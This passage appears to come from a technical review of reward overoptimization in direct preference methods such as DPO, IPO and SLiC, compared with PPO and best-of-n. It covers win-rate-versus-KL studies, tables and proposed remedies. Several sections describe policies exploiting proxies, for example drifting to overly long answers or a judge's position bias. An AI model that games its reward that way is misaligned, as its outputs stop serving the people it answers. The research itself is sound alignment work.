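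Even after four rounds, Wolf and colleagues found a small amount of overoptimization in every configuration. Policies that continued from the previous round instead of restarting from the original model often failed to recover if they had overoptimized early.

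## Do DPO, IPO and SLiC overoptimize, and where do they peak?

DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate reward model to exploit, yet their win rates also rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows. The main evidence comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained 63 policies on one summarization task. They plot the peaks without listing their KL values, and the curves differ between model sizes, so no single KL value marks where overoptimization begins. Later studies found a similar decline in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested several remedies. Most of these raise quality or keep a policy near its peak, but none has been clearly shown to let a policy move further from the reference policy before its quality falls.

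### The Pythia experiment

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained each model on 92,000 preference pairs, separately for each of the 21 combinations of loss and $\beta$. One pass through the data took about 720 updates. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, presented in random order because model judges tend to favor one position.

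For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference policy increased. This happened both across final policies trained with different values of $\beta$ and within single runs as training went on. The final policies had all trained on the same amount of data, so too much training can't by itself explain the pattern across them. Distance from the reference policy is a better explanation.

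With small values of $\beta$, which constrain the policy loosely, most runs reached their best win rate after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. That is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. Even so, limiting training to one epoch doesn't prevent overoptimization.

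For the same $\beta$, the smallest policies, with 1 billion parameters, reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger ones and had lower win rates, which began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policies were less prone to overoptimization.

This differs from PPO, where Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL. The results are compatible, because in a direct method the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a smaller policy comes with a smaller proxy. Gao and colleagues used the same proxy for both policy sizes. When they did use smaller proxies, the decline was steeper.

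To check that the pattern wasn't specific to Pythia or to summaries, Rafailov and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on Anthropic's dataset of dialogues with human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested DPO and SLiC, but not IPO, and found similar overoptimization in the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate.

### Does IPO peak later?

In the Pythia experiment, DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO ended at a lower KL for the same $\beta$ and seemed less prone to overoptimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no decline.

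This is plausible because only IPO's loss has a fixed target for the implicit reward gap. Unlike DPO, SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches 1. SLiC still performed no better than DPO, so the continued widening is probably not the main cause of DPO's decline.

But these results don't show that IPO peaks at a higher KL. If its runs stopped short of the KL where DPO starts to decline, IPO would appear not to overoptimize even if its quality followed the same curve. Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ also favors IPO, because near the starting policy DPO needs about twice IPO's $\beta$ for the same restraint. A fair test would train IPO to the KL divergences where DPO declined, by using a smaller $\beta$ or training longer. With the 1-billion-parameter model, IPO declined early as the other two did, so its fixed target doesn't guarantee that it avoids early overoptimization.

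In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) instead tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of eight direct methods, then compared the best configurations. DPO and IPO performed almost equally well.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reprints scores for existing methods from earlier work, and DPO was clearly ahead in these.

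| Source | Model and test | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% | not tested |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 19.1% | not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 35.6% | 26.9% |

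All the figures are win rates judged by a language model. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 are sets of general instructions, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length. The SLiC column refers to the older loss, which has no reference policy, so its figures are weak evidence about the version that Rafailov and colleagues tested.

The disagreement between the two sources suggests that the ranking of DPO and IPO depends on tuning and the starting model. Neither set of scores shows the KL divergence of the best policy. Gorbatovski and colleagues plot quality against KL, but as a Pareto front, which can't fall as KL rises, so it wouldn't show a decline.

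### What the fitted curve shows

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO curve of Gao and colleagues, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, to their data, with win rate in place of gold reward. Here $\beta$ is again a fitted coefficient. The curve's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the PPO curve, so these fits don't establish that direct methods follow the same law as PPO.

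The two successful curves both rise quickly and fall slowly, while a quadratic in KL falls as steeply as it rises. Suppose each curve starts at zero and peaks at 9 nats. The quadratic in KL returns to zero at 18 nats, the quadratic in $d$ at 36, and the PPO curve at about 66. The fits therefore show that quality declines more slowly than it rises, but not which law it follows. Runs far beyond the peak would separate the candidates better, because their predictions differ most there.

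The formula also implies that the reference policy, at $d=0$, has a win rate of zero. In practice, a fine-tuned model wins some comparisons before any preference training, and the starting model in the summarization test by Gorbatovski and colleagues won 36%. The PPO curve is therefore a convenient summary of the middle of the range, and a peak KL calculated from its coefficients would be approximate.

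### Loss and accuracy give no warning

A developer might try to detect the peak without paying for a judge by tracking implicit-reward accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the policy's implicit reward ranks the winner above the loser. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO they found a weak positive correlation across model sizes, because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries, but accuracy did not predict win rate among models of the same size.

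Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a lower loss usually goes with better performance, but here it did not. Loss and accuracy are measured on responses already in the dataset, while win rate depends on what the policy itself writes, so a policy can rank the dataset's pairs correctly and still write worse answers.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested the standard precaution of stopping training at the lowest validation loss. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labeled comparisons. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the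 highest win rate.

The peak came after several epochs in one study, but within a quarter of an epoch in the Pythia experiment. The two studies differ in models, data and training method, so the number of epochs, like $\beta$, doesn't transfer between them.

Comparing losses between runs with different $\beta$ is even less informative, as Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. DPO's loss depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses. A gap of 100 nats at $\beta=0.01$ and a gap of 50 nats at $\beta=0.02$ both give a loss of 0.31, though the first policy has changed the relative probabilities far more.

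Kruzhilov found such cases in real training. Two runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, one with twice the $\beta$ and half the learning rate of the other, had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. Two runs constructed the same way on another dataset differed tenfold in KL. To find the peak, a developer has to generate answers and have them judged, and must also measure the KL to know where on that axis the peak falls.

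### How precise are the peaks?

The Pythia curves are stronger evidence that a decline occurs than of where it begins. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two neighboring points on a curve can easily appear in the wrong order. Where the curve is flat near its top, this noise could move the apparent peak a long way.

Win rate also saturates, while a reward score does not. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same improvement in reward that raises a win rate from 50% to 68% raises a 90% win rate only to 95%. In the summarization test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, seven of the eight tuned methods scored between 90% and 93%. Differences in quality at that level are hard to detect even with their 500 prompts. A win rate also counts a slightly worse summary and a disastrous one as one loss each. If heavy optimization produces a few disastrous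 answers, average gold reward could begin to fall before the win rate does.

The choice of judge also affects the results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, scored five methods on Anthropic's dialogue data with both a reward model and GPT-4. Length-penalized DPO ranked second under the reward model, with a win rate of 84%, and last under GPT-4, with 58%. If a method's ranking can depend this much on the judge, the point where quality peaks could too. The Pythia experiment used one model judge and no human raters.

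That experiment also didn't include best-of-n or PPO. Its curves can't show whether direct methods peak earlier than those two, because the published PPO and best-of-n curves use different models, data and judges.

### A smaller β does not always mean a higher KL

Researchers usually treat $\beta$ as controlling how far a direct method moves from its reference policy. Kruzhilov shows that in DPO, $\beta$ also changes the size of each update, and that the two effects can work against each other.

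Write $m=\Delta/\beta$ for the log-ratio gap between winner and loser. DPO's loss on one pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. At the start, when $m=0$, the derivative has size $\beta/2$, so halving $\beta$ halves the first update under plain gradient descent. Suppose training effectively stops once the derivative is smaller than some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for gradient noise, a shrinking learning rate and limited training time. Then the gap stops growing at

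$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the policy hardly moves from its starting point. The final gap is largest at $\beta\approx4.6\tau$ and shrinks as $\beta$ increases further.

Experiments with plain gradient descent matched this shape. The final KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at $\beta=0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, but it barely changed during training when $\beta$ was very small. Someone who gradually lowered $\beta$ to look for overoptimization could therefore see KL stop rising and wrongly conclude that the method was robust.

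Most developers use adaptive optimizers, which rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient and hide much of this effect until $\beta$ is very small. Rafailov and colleagues used one, and the KL divergence in their runs clearly depended on $\beta$, so the effect probably didn't distort their curves much.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by $\beta$ and subtract a constant:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}\right)$$

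The new loss leaves the best policy unchanged, but its derivative is $-\sigma(-\beta m)$, without the extra factor of $\beta$. In the simplified model, a smaller $\beta$ now always leads to a larger gap. Losses are also easier to compare between runs. Kruzhilov doesn't claim better performance, and a comparison over eight random seeds with matched learning rates found no statistically significant difference. The new loss makes it easier to choose a $\beta$ that stops near the peak, but it doesn't raise the peak or delay the decline.

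### Adjusting β for each pair

Lee and colleagues instead let $\beta$ vary between preference pairs during training. Their method, ε-DPO, asks whether a slightly higher or lower $\beta$ would separate a pair's winner from its loser more clearly. Training extra models to answer this would be far too expensive. Lee and colleagues approximate them by combining the raw next-token scores (logits) of the current policy, $f_\theta$, and the reference policy, $f_{\text{ref}}$. For a slightly lower value, $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$, the approximation is

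$$(1+\varepsilon)f_\theta-\varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$$

which exaggerates what training has changed so far. A similar mixture with the opposite signs approximates a higher $\beta$. If separation improves steadily in one direction, the method uses the $\beta$ on that side for this pair. Otherwise it leaves $\beta$ alone. The average over the batch becomes the starting value for the next update. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so this takes no extra passes through the models.

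On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct to 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. Lee and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL divergence for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, at four values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5. The best ε-DPO policy beat the best DPO policy. TR-DPO, an older method that periodically updates the reference policy during training, ended at a higher KL divergence than ε-DPO and had a lower win rate at the same KL.

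This is evidence of a higher peak, but four policies per method are too few to show whether the peak moved to a different KL divergence. The result also doesn't show that ε-DPO prevents a decline. Within one epoch on Llama 3, larger values of $\varepsilon$ made both the KL divergence and the win rate rise faster, so ε-DPO may reach its peak sooner.

### Reweighting old responses

Importance sampling targets a different weakness. DPO's loss restrains the policy on the responses in the dataset, but as training proceeds, the policy writes fewer responses like those. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

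$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Pairs count for more when the current policy is more likely to generate them. If the dataset came from the reference policy and covered everything the current policy might generate, the weighted average would equal the loss on fresh samples. Nguyen and colleagues cap the raw weights because they vary enormously.

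They tested the method, IS-DPO, on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. As in the synthetic experiments with PPO, a gold reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the results. At $\beta=0.01$, ordinary DPO, DPO with a length penalty, and DPO with an added imitation loss on the winning responses all peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO's win rate kept rising or stayed level through two epochs.

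Its KL divergence leveled off at about $d=5.5$, or 30 nats, because the weights shrink during training. DPO tends to make both responses in a pair less likely, and if each becomes a tenth as likely as before, the pair's weight falls to 0.01. As more weights approach zero, the updates get smaller and training gradually stops, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping.

So IS-DPO avoids the decline mainly by stopping before it. On one task it stopped at 30 nats, and quality might have fallen or kept rising beyond that point. IS-DPO probably raised the peak somewhat too. At $\beta=0.1$ it reached a higher KL and a higher win rate than the other methods, and it had the highest average win rate at every penalty strength tested. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 74%, compared with 71% for DPO.

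### Penalizing uncertain gains

Several methods aim to reduce overoptimization by giving less weight to improvements that the preference data support only weakly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty to discourage very large increases in a response's probability.

According to that paper's analysis, DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting the reward, but a large $\beta$ biases its result. χPO can avoid overoptimization with a smaller $\beta$. In the summarization test by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO was the only existing remedy that didn't overoptimize at $\beta=0.01$. But its peak was not always higher than DPO's. On the dialogue data, with GPT-4 as the judge, χPO had a win rate of 67%, 4 points below DPO's.

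χPO's guarantee also assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the reference policy. UltraFeedback breaks this assumption because its responses came from a range of models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues designed their method, PEPO, for such data. It splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small set of additional weights on each with a loss like DPO's. When generating an answer, it scores each option by the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale. An answer that only one model overrates therefore gains little. Applying this rule to whole answers is slow, so the main experiments apply it token by token.

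PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off instead of falling as DPO's did, using two subsets for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for the 8-billion-parameter one. More subsets made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member of the ensemble then trained on less data. PEPO also peaked higher than the other remedies. At each method's best epoch, PEPO's win rate against the starting model was 76% for Llama and 87% for Mistral, compared with 71% and 83% for χPO. PEPO also improved on DPO with Yi-34B, the largest model in any of these studies.

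Barla and colleagues plot these results against epochs, so the plateau has two possible explanations. PEPO might stop the policy from moving further, as IS-DPO does, or the policy might keep moving in ways that no longer reduce its quality. Overoptimization would start at a higher KL divergence only in the second case. Measuring the KL divergence at each epoch would help distinguish the two.

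## What do direct comparisons at equal KL show?

A few studies plot quality against KL for two or more methods, using the same judge. In the most thorough, training on the current policy's own responses gave better quality at equal KL than training on a fixed dataset with the same loss. In other comparisons, best-of-n did better than trained policies at low KL, and DPO did better than PPO on one simple task. These studies are better evidence of how much quality each method gains at a given KL than of the KL at which quality peaks.

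### The same loss, online and offline

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline alignment by training policies with the IPO loss both ways. The policy and the proxy preference model each had 770 million parameters, and the gold preference model had 11 billion. The gold model first relabeled an existing preference dataset. In the offline runs, the policy trained directly on the relabeled pairs. In the online runs, the proxy model trained on those pairs and then chose between two responses from the current policy. The researchers repeated this on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena's side-by-side chatbot comparisons.

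Tang and colleagues also used the gold model to compare each policy's responses on 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, a policy they had trained online against the gold model. Because this opponent was strong, win rates were less likely to saturate. To estimate the KL divergence, they sampled one response to each of 256 prompts and computed the divergence exactly at each token. This method gave the most precise estimates in the experiment by Amini and colleagues.

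With both versions of IPO, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The online version generally had the higher win rate at a given KL. Its peak was also higher on all four datasets, by a wide margin on summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one on the other two. The curves appear only as plots, without peak KL values, so the difference in peak height is clearer than any difference in the KL at which the peaks occur.

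Only the offline method had a hyperparameter sweep, which makes the online method's advantage more convincing on three of the datasets. On summaries, the online configuration was based on extensive tuning in earlier work, so the two methods were more evenly tuned.

### How well does online IPO stand in for PPO?

Tang and colleagues chose IPO because PPO requires fresh samples from the current policy and has no obvious offline version. IPO also avoids training a value network. They expected some of their findings to carry over to other algorithms, and a short calculation supports this.

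With $m$ again for the log-ratio gap between winner and loser, IPO's loss is the average of $(m-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$. The default in these experiments was $\tau=0.1$, which sets a target gap of 5 nats. (The main text of the paper misprints this target and inverts the ratio in the KL formula, but an appendix gives the loss in its standard form.) Expanding the square gives $m^2-m/\tau$ plus a constant. Over pairs that the current policy has just written, the average gradient of $m^2$ is four times the gradient of the KL divergence. The average gradient of $m$ is four times the gradient of the policy's win rate against its present self, $\pi_{\text{now}}$, with the proxy as judge. A gradient step on the IPO loss therefore moves in the direction

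$$\frac{4}{\tau}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[P(\pi_\theta\succ\pi_{\text{now}})-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

This is the penalized PPO objective with a win rate in place of the proxy score. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so online IPO gains little from a response with an extreme proxy score, whereas PPO can gain a lot. PPO might therefore overoptimize the same proxy sooner.

The proxy for online IPO was a preference model that read both responses at once and slightly favored one position. Tang and colleagues found that online training could easily exploit this bias, so they had the model score each pair in both orders.

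### What data does the offline method need?

An online run trains on a far more varied set of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this variety explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training on them in random order was little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chat Arena, where the offline policy came much closer to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling lowered the win rate at a given KL. On most of the datasets, then, variety wasn't enough, and the pairs also had to resemble what the policy was writing at that point in training.

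Better responses in the offline data didn't help either. In one test, the final online policies, which had very high win rates, wrote both responses in every pair, and the gold model labeled the pairs. The policy trained offline on this data barely improved on the reference policy. Tang and colleagues point out that the theory behind IPO assumes data that cover every possible response, while a highly trained policy writes only a narrow range. The reference policy was learning to rank responses it would almost never have written, which may have taught it little about ranking its own.

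Pairs of responses worked much better if at least one came from the reference policy. One dataset paired the reference policy's responses with those of an online policy after 800 training steps. Another paired the 800-step policy's responses with those of the 4,000-step policy. Both datasets paired a weaker policy with a stronger one, but the first gave a better trade-off between KL and win rate.

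The original dataset was also hard to improve on. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference policy on both responses in each pair, so the dataset already resembled the policy's output. For developers training offline, this suggests sampling new pairs from the reference policy and having them labeled, rather than collecting the best responses available from other models.

### Classification accuracy, loss function and policy size

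The offline policies were better than the online ones at ranking the dataset's pairs but worse at writing responses. Their implicit rewards were higher for the preferred response in 60% to 70% of pairs, compared with less than half for the online policies. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate, as Rafailov and colleagues also found in their Pythia experiment.

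The proxy preference models were more accurate than the policies, at 70% to 90% on their training pairs. But their accuracy on the online policy's responses fell as training moved the policy away from the data they were trained on. This can partly explain the decline of the online runs, since the policy was learning from increasingly unreliable labels.

None of the policies could rank pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. If the preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that fully optimized its objective would rank such pairs almost perfectly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal. The theoretical prediction that different methods behave alike at equal KL assumes near-perfect optimization, which these runs didn't achieve.

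Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a loss that imitates the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still did better than offline training on summaries and helpfulness. The two differed little on Chat Arena, where offline training was slightly ahead at high KL. With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that compare winners with losers.

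The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew, but it did not close. The researchers trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same small proxy. Peak quality rose with policy size, but the 3-billion-parameter policies peaked at about the same KL as the 770-million-parameter ones. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding for PPO. Because each size had its own reference policy, the KL values are not strictly comparable across sizes.

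### Why might online training do better?

The online advantage is puzzling because the proxy is trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so sampling more responses and labeling them with the proxy adds no new information about what people prefer.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to weak regularization. In the calculation above, the $m^2$ term acts as a KL penalty only because the current policy generated the pairs. On a fixed dataset whose responses all come from the same source, the average of $m^2$ is twice the variance of the log-ratio across those responses. This variance doesn't change if every response in the dataset becomes ten times less likely, so the loss doesn't penalize such a shift, even though the lost probability must go to unlabeled responses outside the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues show that the offline gradient contains a term that lowers the probability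 of both winners and losers and grows with the forward KL.

They illustrated this with a toy problem that had four possible answers. With a large $\beta$, which kept the policy near the reference, the gradient of the squared term pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. As $\beta$ fell, the two directions quickly separated and could even become opposed.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on experiments with online and offline DPO. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare the results with human-written summaries. In the single round of online training, a policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The reward model had been trained on the same preference pairs as offline DPO, and both versions used the same hyperparameters.

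| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from the reference policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Additional training can't explain the gap, since a second offline epoch raised the smaller model only to 52.2%. But the researchers didn't match the policies by KL, so an online policy could have a higher win rate partly because it moved further from the reference model. They partly addressed this by scoring each policy on how well it fitted the preference data, with a penalty for KL divergence. An online round improved the offline DPO policy by that measure too.

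The paper proves that the two routes lead to the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions and optimization is exact. Any advantage must therefore come from a failure of these assumptions or from how networks learn in practice. The researchers argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions. If so, the preference data are enough to find a good, simple reward model, and the second stage only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while offline DPO has to search among all policies.

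Several results fit this account. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also about as good at choosing best-of-n summaries as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

The researchers then tested two tasks on which judging should be about as hard as writing, and the online advantage almost disappeared. For two-word summaries, an online round raised the offline policy's win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so an accurate judge would have to know the text the policy was trying to produce. The online round changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

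The two-word result also fits the regularization explanation, because a dataset can cover a much larger share of possible two-word answers than of possible full-length summaries. The word-overlap result is harder to explain by regularization.

The paper's evidence that weak regularization isn't the whole explanation is mixed. It cites earlier work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap to online methods, which is good evidence that something else contributes. Its argument that both versions of DPO used the same regularizer is less convincing, because the calculation by Nguyen and colleagues shows that the same formula can restrain a policy well on its own samples and poorly on old ones.

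Both mechanisms could operate together, but they suggest different remedies. A KL penalty measured on fresh samples should reduce the offline decline if weak regularization is the cause. But if separate reward models learn more from the same data, the online policy has a better proxy, and a penalty on the offline policy won't make up for its worse one.

### DPO against PPO on movie reviews

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, an offline method, achieved higher reward than PPO, an online method, at equal KL. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier both to label the preference pairs and to supply the true reward. The PPO runs had KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and the DPO runs used four values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 5. They measured reward and KL every 100 steps until the runs converged.

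DPO had a higher true reward than PPO at every KL. It also beat versions of PPO that trained on the true reward instead of a learned one. Those versions had no proxy error to exploit and in theory should reach the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, so their shortfall must come from imperfect optimization. The experiment therefore shows that DPO achieved a better trade-off than these implementations of PPO, but it provides little evidence about which method overoptimizes first.

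This result is compatible with the online advantage that Tang and colleagues found. They changed only the source of the responses, whereas DPO and PPO also differ in their losses and tuning, and PPO uses a value network. Fresh samples can help even if a particular version of PPO uses them poorly. The movie-review task also suited DPO because the classifier's labels contained no human disagreement and the reward was simple.

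Rafailov and colleagues ran best-of-n on other tasks, but compared it with DPO only by win rate. In dialogue, the gains from best-of-n leveled off at about 128 draws, a KL divergence of 3.9 nats by the usual formula. DPO did as well or better, but the two can't be compared at equal KL without DPO's KL divergence.

### Best-of-n against DPO and IPO

Gui and colleagues compared best-of-8 with DPO and IPO on dialogue and Reddit summaries, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A public reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the results, so by the usual formulas best-of-8 wins 89% of comparisons with the reference policy at a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats. The researchers also trained a policy, called BoNBoN, to imitate best-of-8 with a single sample.

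BoNBoN had a much better trade-off between win rate and estimated KL than DPO or IPO at any tested $\beta$. DPO and IPO could match its win rate only with much larger changes elsewhere, including responses that were nearly twice as long on average. The KL estimates did not clearly reflect these differences in length, so policies at similar KL could still behave quite differently.

Here, training on pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses from the reference policy worked substantially better than training on the original datasets. This supports the finding by Tang and colleagues that offline methods do best with data close to the reference policy.

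Part of BoNBoN's loss is an IPO loss whose target comes from best-of-n itself. Because best-of-n reweights a response at proxy rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, the log-ratio gap between the best and worst of $n$ draws is $(n-1)(\log u_{\text{best}}-\log u_{\text{worst}})$, and its average is

$$(n-1)\Big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}\Big)$$

For $n=8$ this is about 18 nats, 15 times the policy's KL divergence. Best-of-8 produces such a large gap mainly by almost never returning the worst responses, which adds little KL divergence.

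The direct losses constrain the gap between the winning and losing responses, but policies with the same gap can have very different KL divergences and write very different text. A policy trained only to match the gap can do so by making both responses less likely, with a larger drop for the loser. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN prevents this with a second term that trains the policy to imitate the best response.

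The comparison covers only a small part of the KL axis, since best-of-8 stops at 1.2 nats. The judge used for evaluation also selected the best-of-8 responses, so best-of-n had no proxy error to exploit. Best-of-n was more efficient here, but that advantage could disappear at higher KL with an imperfect reward model.

### DPO against GRPO in an audio task

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with GRPO at equal $\beta$. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two equalizer settings, written in a fixed format. The reward came from a map of listeners' preferences based on about 90,000 responses. The table shows how often each model used the required format on an unfamiliar kind of request.

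| $\beta$ | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

Stylianou and colleagues conclude that a low $\beta$ lets DPO models drift toward malformed answers that the dataset doesn't penalize. GRPO avoids this because the model generates such answers during training and receives the lowest reward for them. This failure is plausible for an offline method, but the sweep is weak evidence for it. The researchers didn't measure KL, and equal $\beta$ doesn't mean equal KL across two such different objectives. At $\beta=0$, the standard DPO loss is constant, so the policy learns nothing from it, and the 0% scores in that row may be those of untrained models given a short prompt. The larger DPO model also did worse at $\beta=1$ than at 0.5, which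 too weak a KL constraint can't explain.

In a further experiment, they applied DPO to policies already trained with GRPO, using those policies' own responses and including malformed ones among the rejected responses. Format success ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the model and the GRPO settings. Suitable data apparently helped, but did not make DPO's formatting fully reliable.

### Which methods have researchers compared?

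The table adds two comparisons from earlier sections, by Gao and colleagues and by Monteiro Paes and colleagues.

| Methods | Source | Judge | KL range | Better at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n and PPO | Gao and colleagues | Separate gold reward model | Best-of-n up to 10 nats, PPO further | Best-of-n at low KL, though PPO later reaches a higher peak |
| Best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and DPO | Monteiro Paes and colleagues | The reward that best-of-n, PPO and GRPO optimized | Best-of-n up to about 8 nats | Best-of-n |
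| Online and offline IPO | Tang and colleagues | Separate gold preference model | Past both peaks, values only plotted | Online IPO |
| DPO and PPO | Rafailov and colleagues | Sentiment classifier that labeled the pairs | PPO targets of 3 to 12 nats | DPO |
| Best-of-8, BoNBoN, DPO and IPO | Gui and colleagues | Reward model that labeled the pairs | Best-of-8 at 1.2 nats, others only plotted | Best-of-8 and BoNBoN |
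| DPO and GRPO | Stylianou and colleagues | Format check and map of listener preferences | Not measured | Unknown |

Only Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO and DPO on the same axis, and they had no gold judge. So none of these studies shows where all three begin to overoptimize under the same conditions.

Three of the studies, using different models and judges, found that best-of-n gains more than trained policies at low KL, making this the best-supported ordering. Good evidence also supports online training over offline training with the same loss. The order of DPO and PPO is unsettled because DPO's lead comes from a task without a separate gold judge, and online IPO is only a proxy for PPO.

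## Why do methods without a reward model overoptimize?

PPO repeatedly scores new responses with a fixed reward model, so it can find and reinforce responses that get higher scores than they should. DPO, IPO and SLiC train on a fixed set of preference pairs and never score new responses, yet their win rates also rise and then fall. The most likely explanation is that the pairs determine the relative probabilities of the rated responses, but not how much probability goes to all other responses. Training can therefore move probability to bad responses that nobody rated.

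Under PPO, an error in the reward model does no harm until the policy samples a response that the reward model scores too highly. In direct methods, the policy itself defines the implicit reward, so if that reward is too high for an unseen response, the policy already generates that response too often.

### One preference, three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$, so it has no preference data on $y_3$.

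| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.00001 | 0.99099 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.102 | 0.0001 | 0.898 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.502 | 0.0006 | 0.498 | 0.40 |

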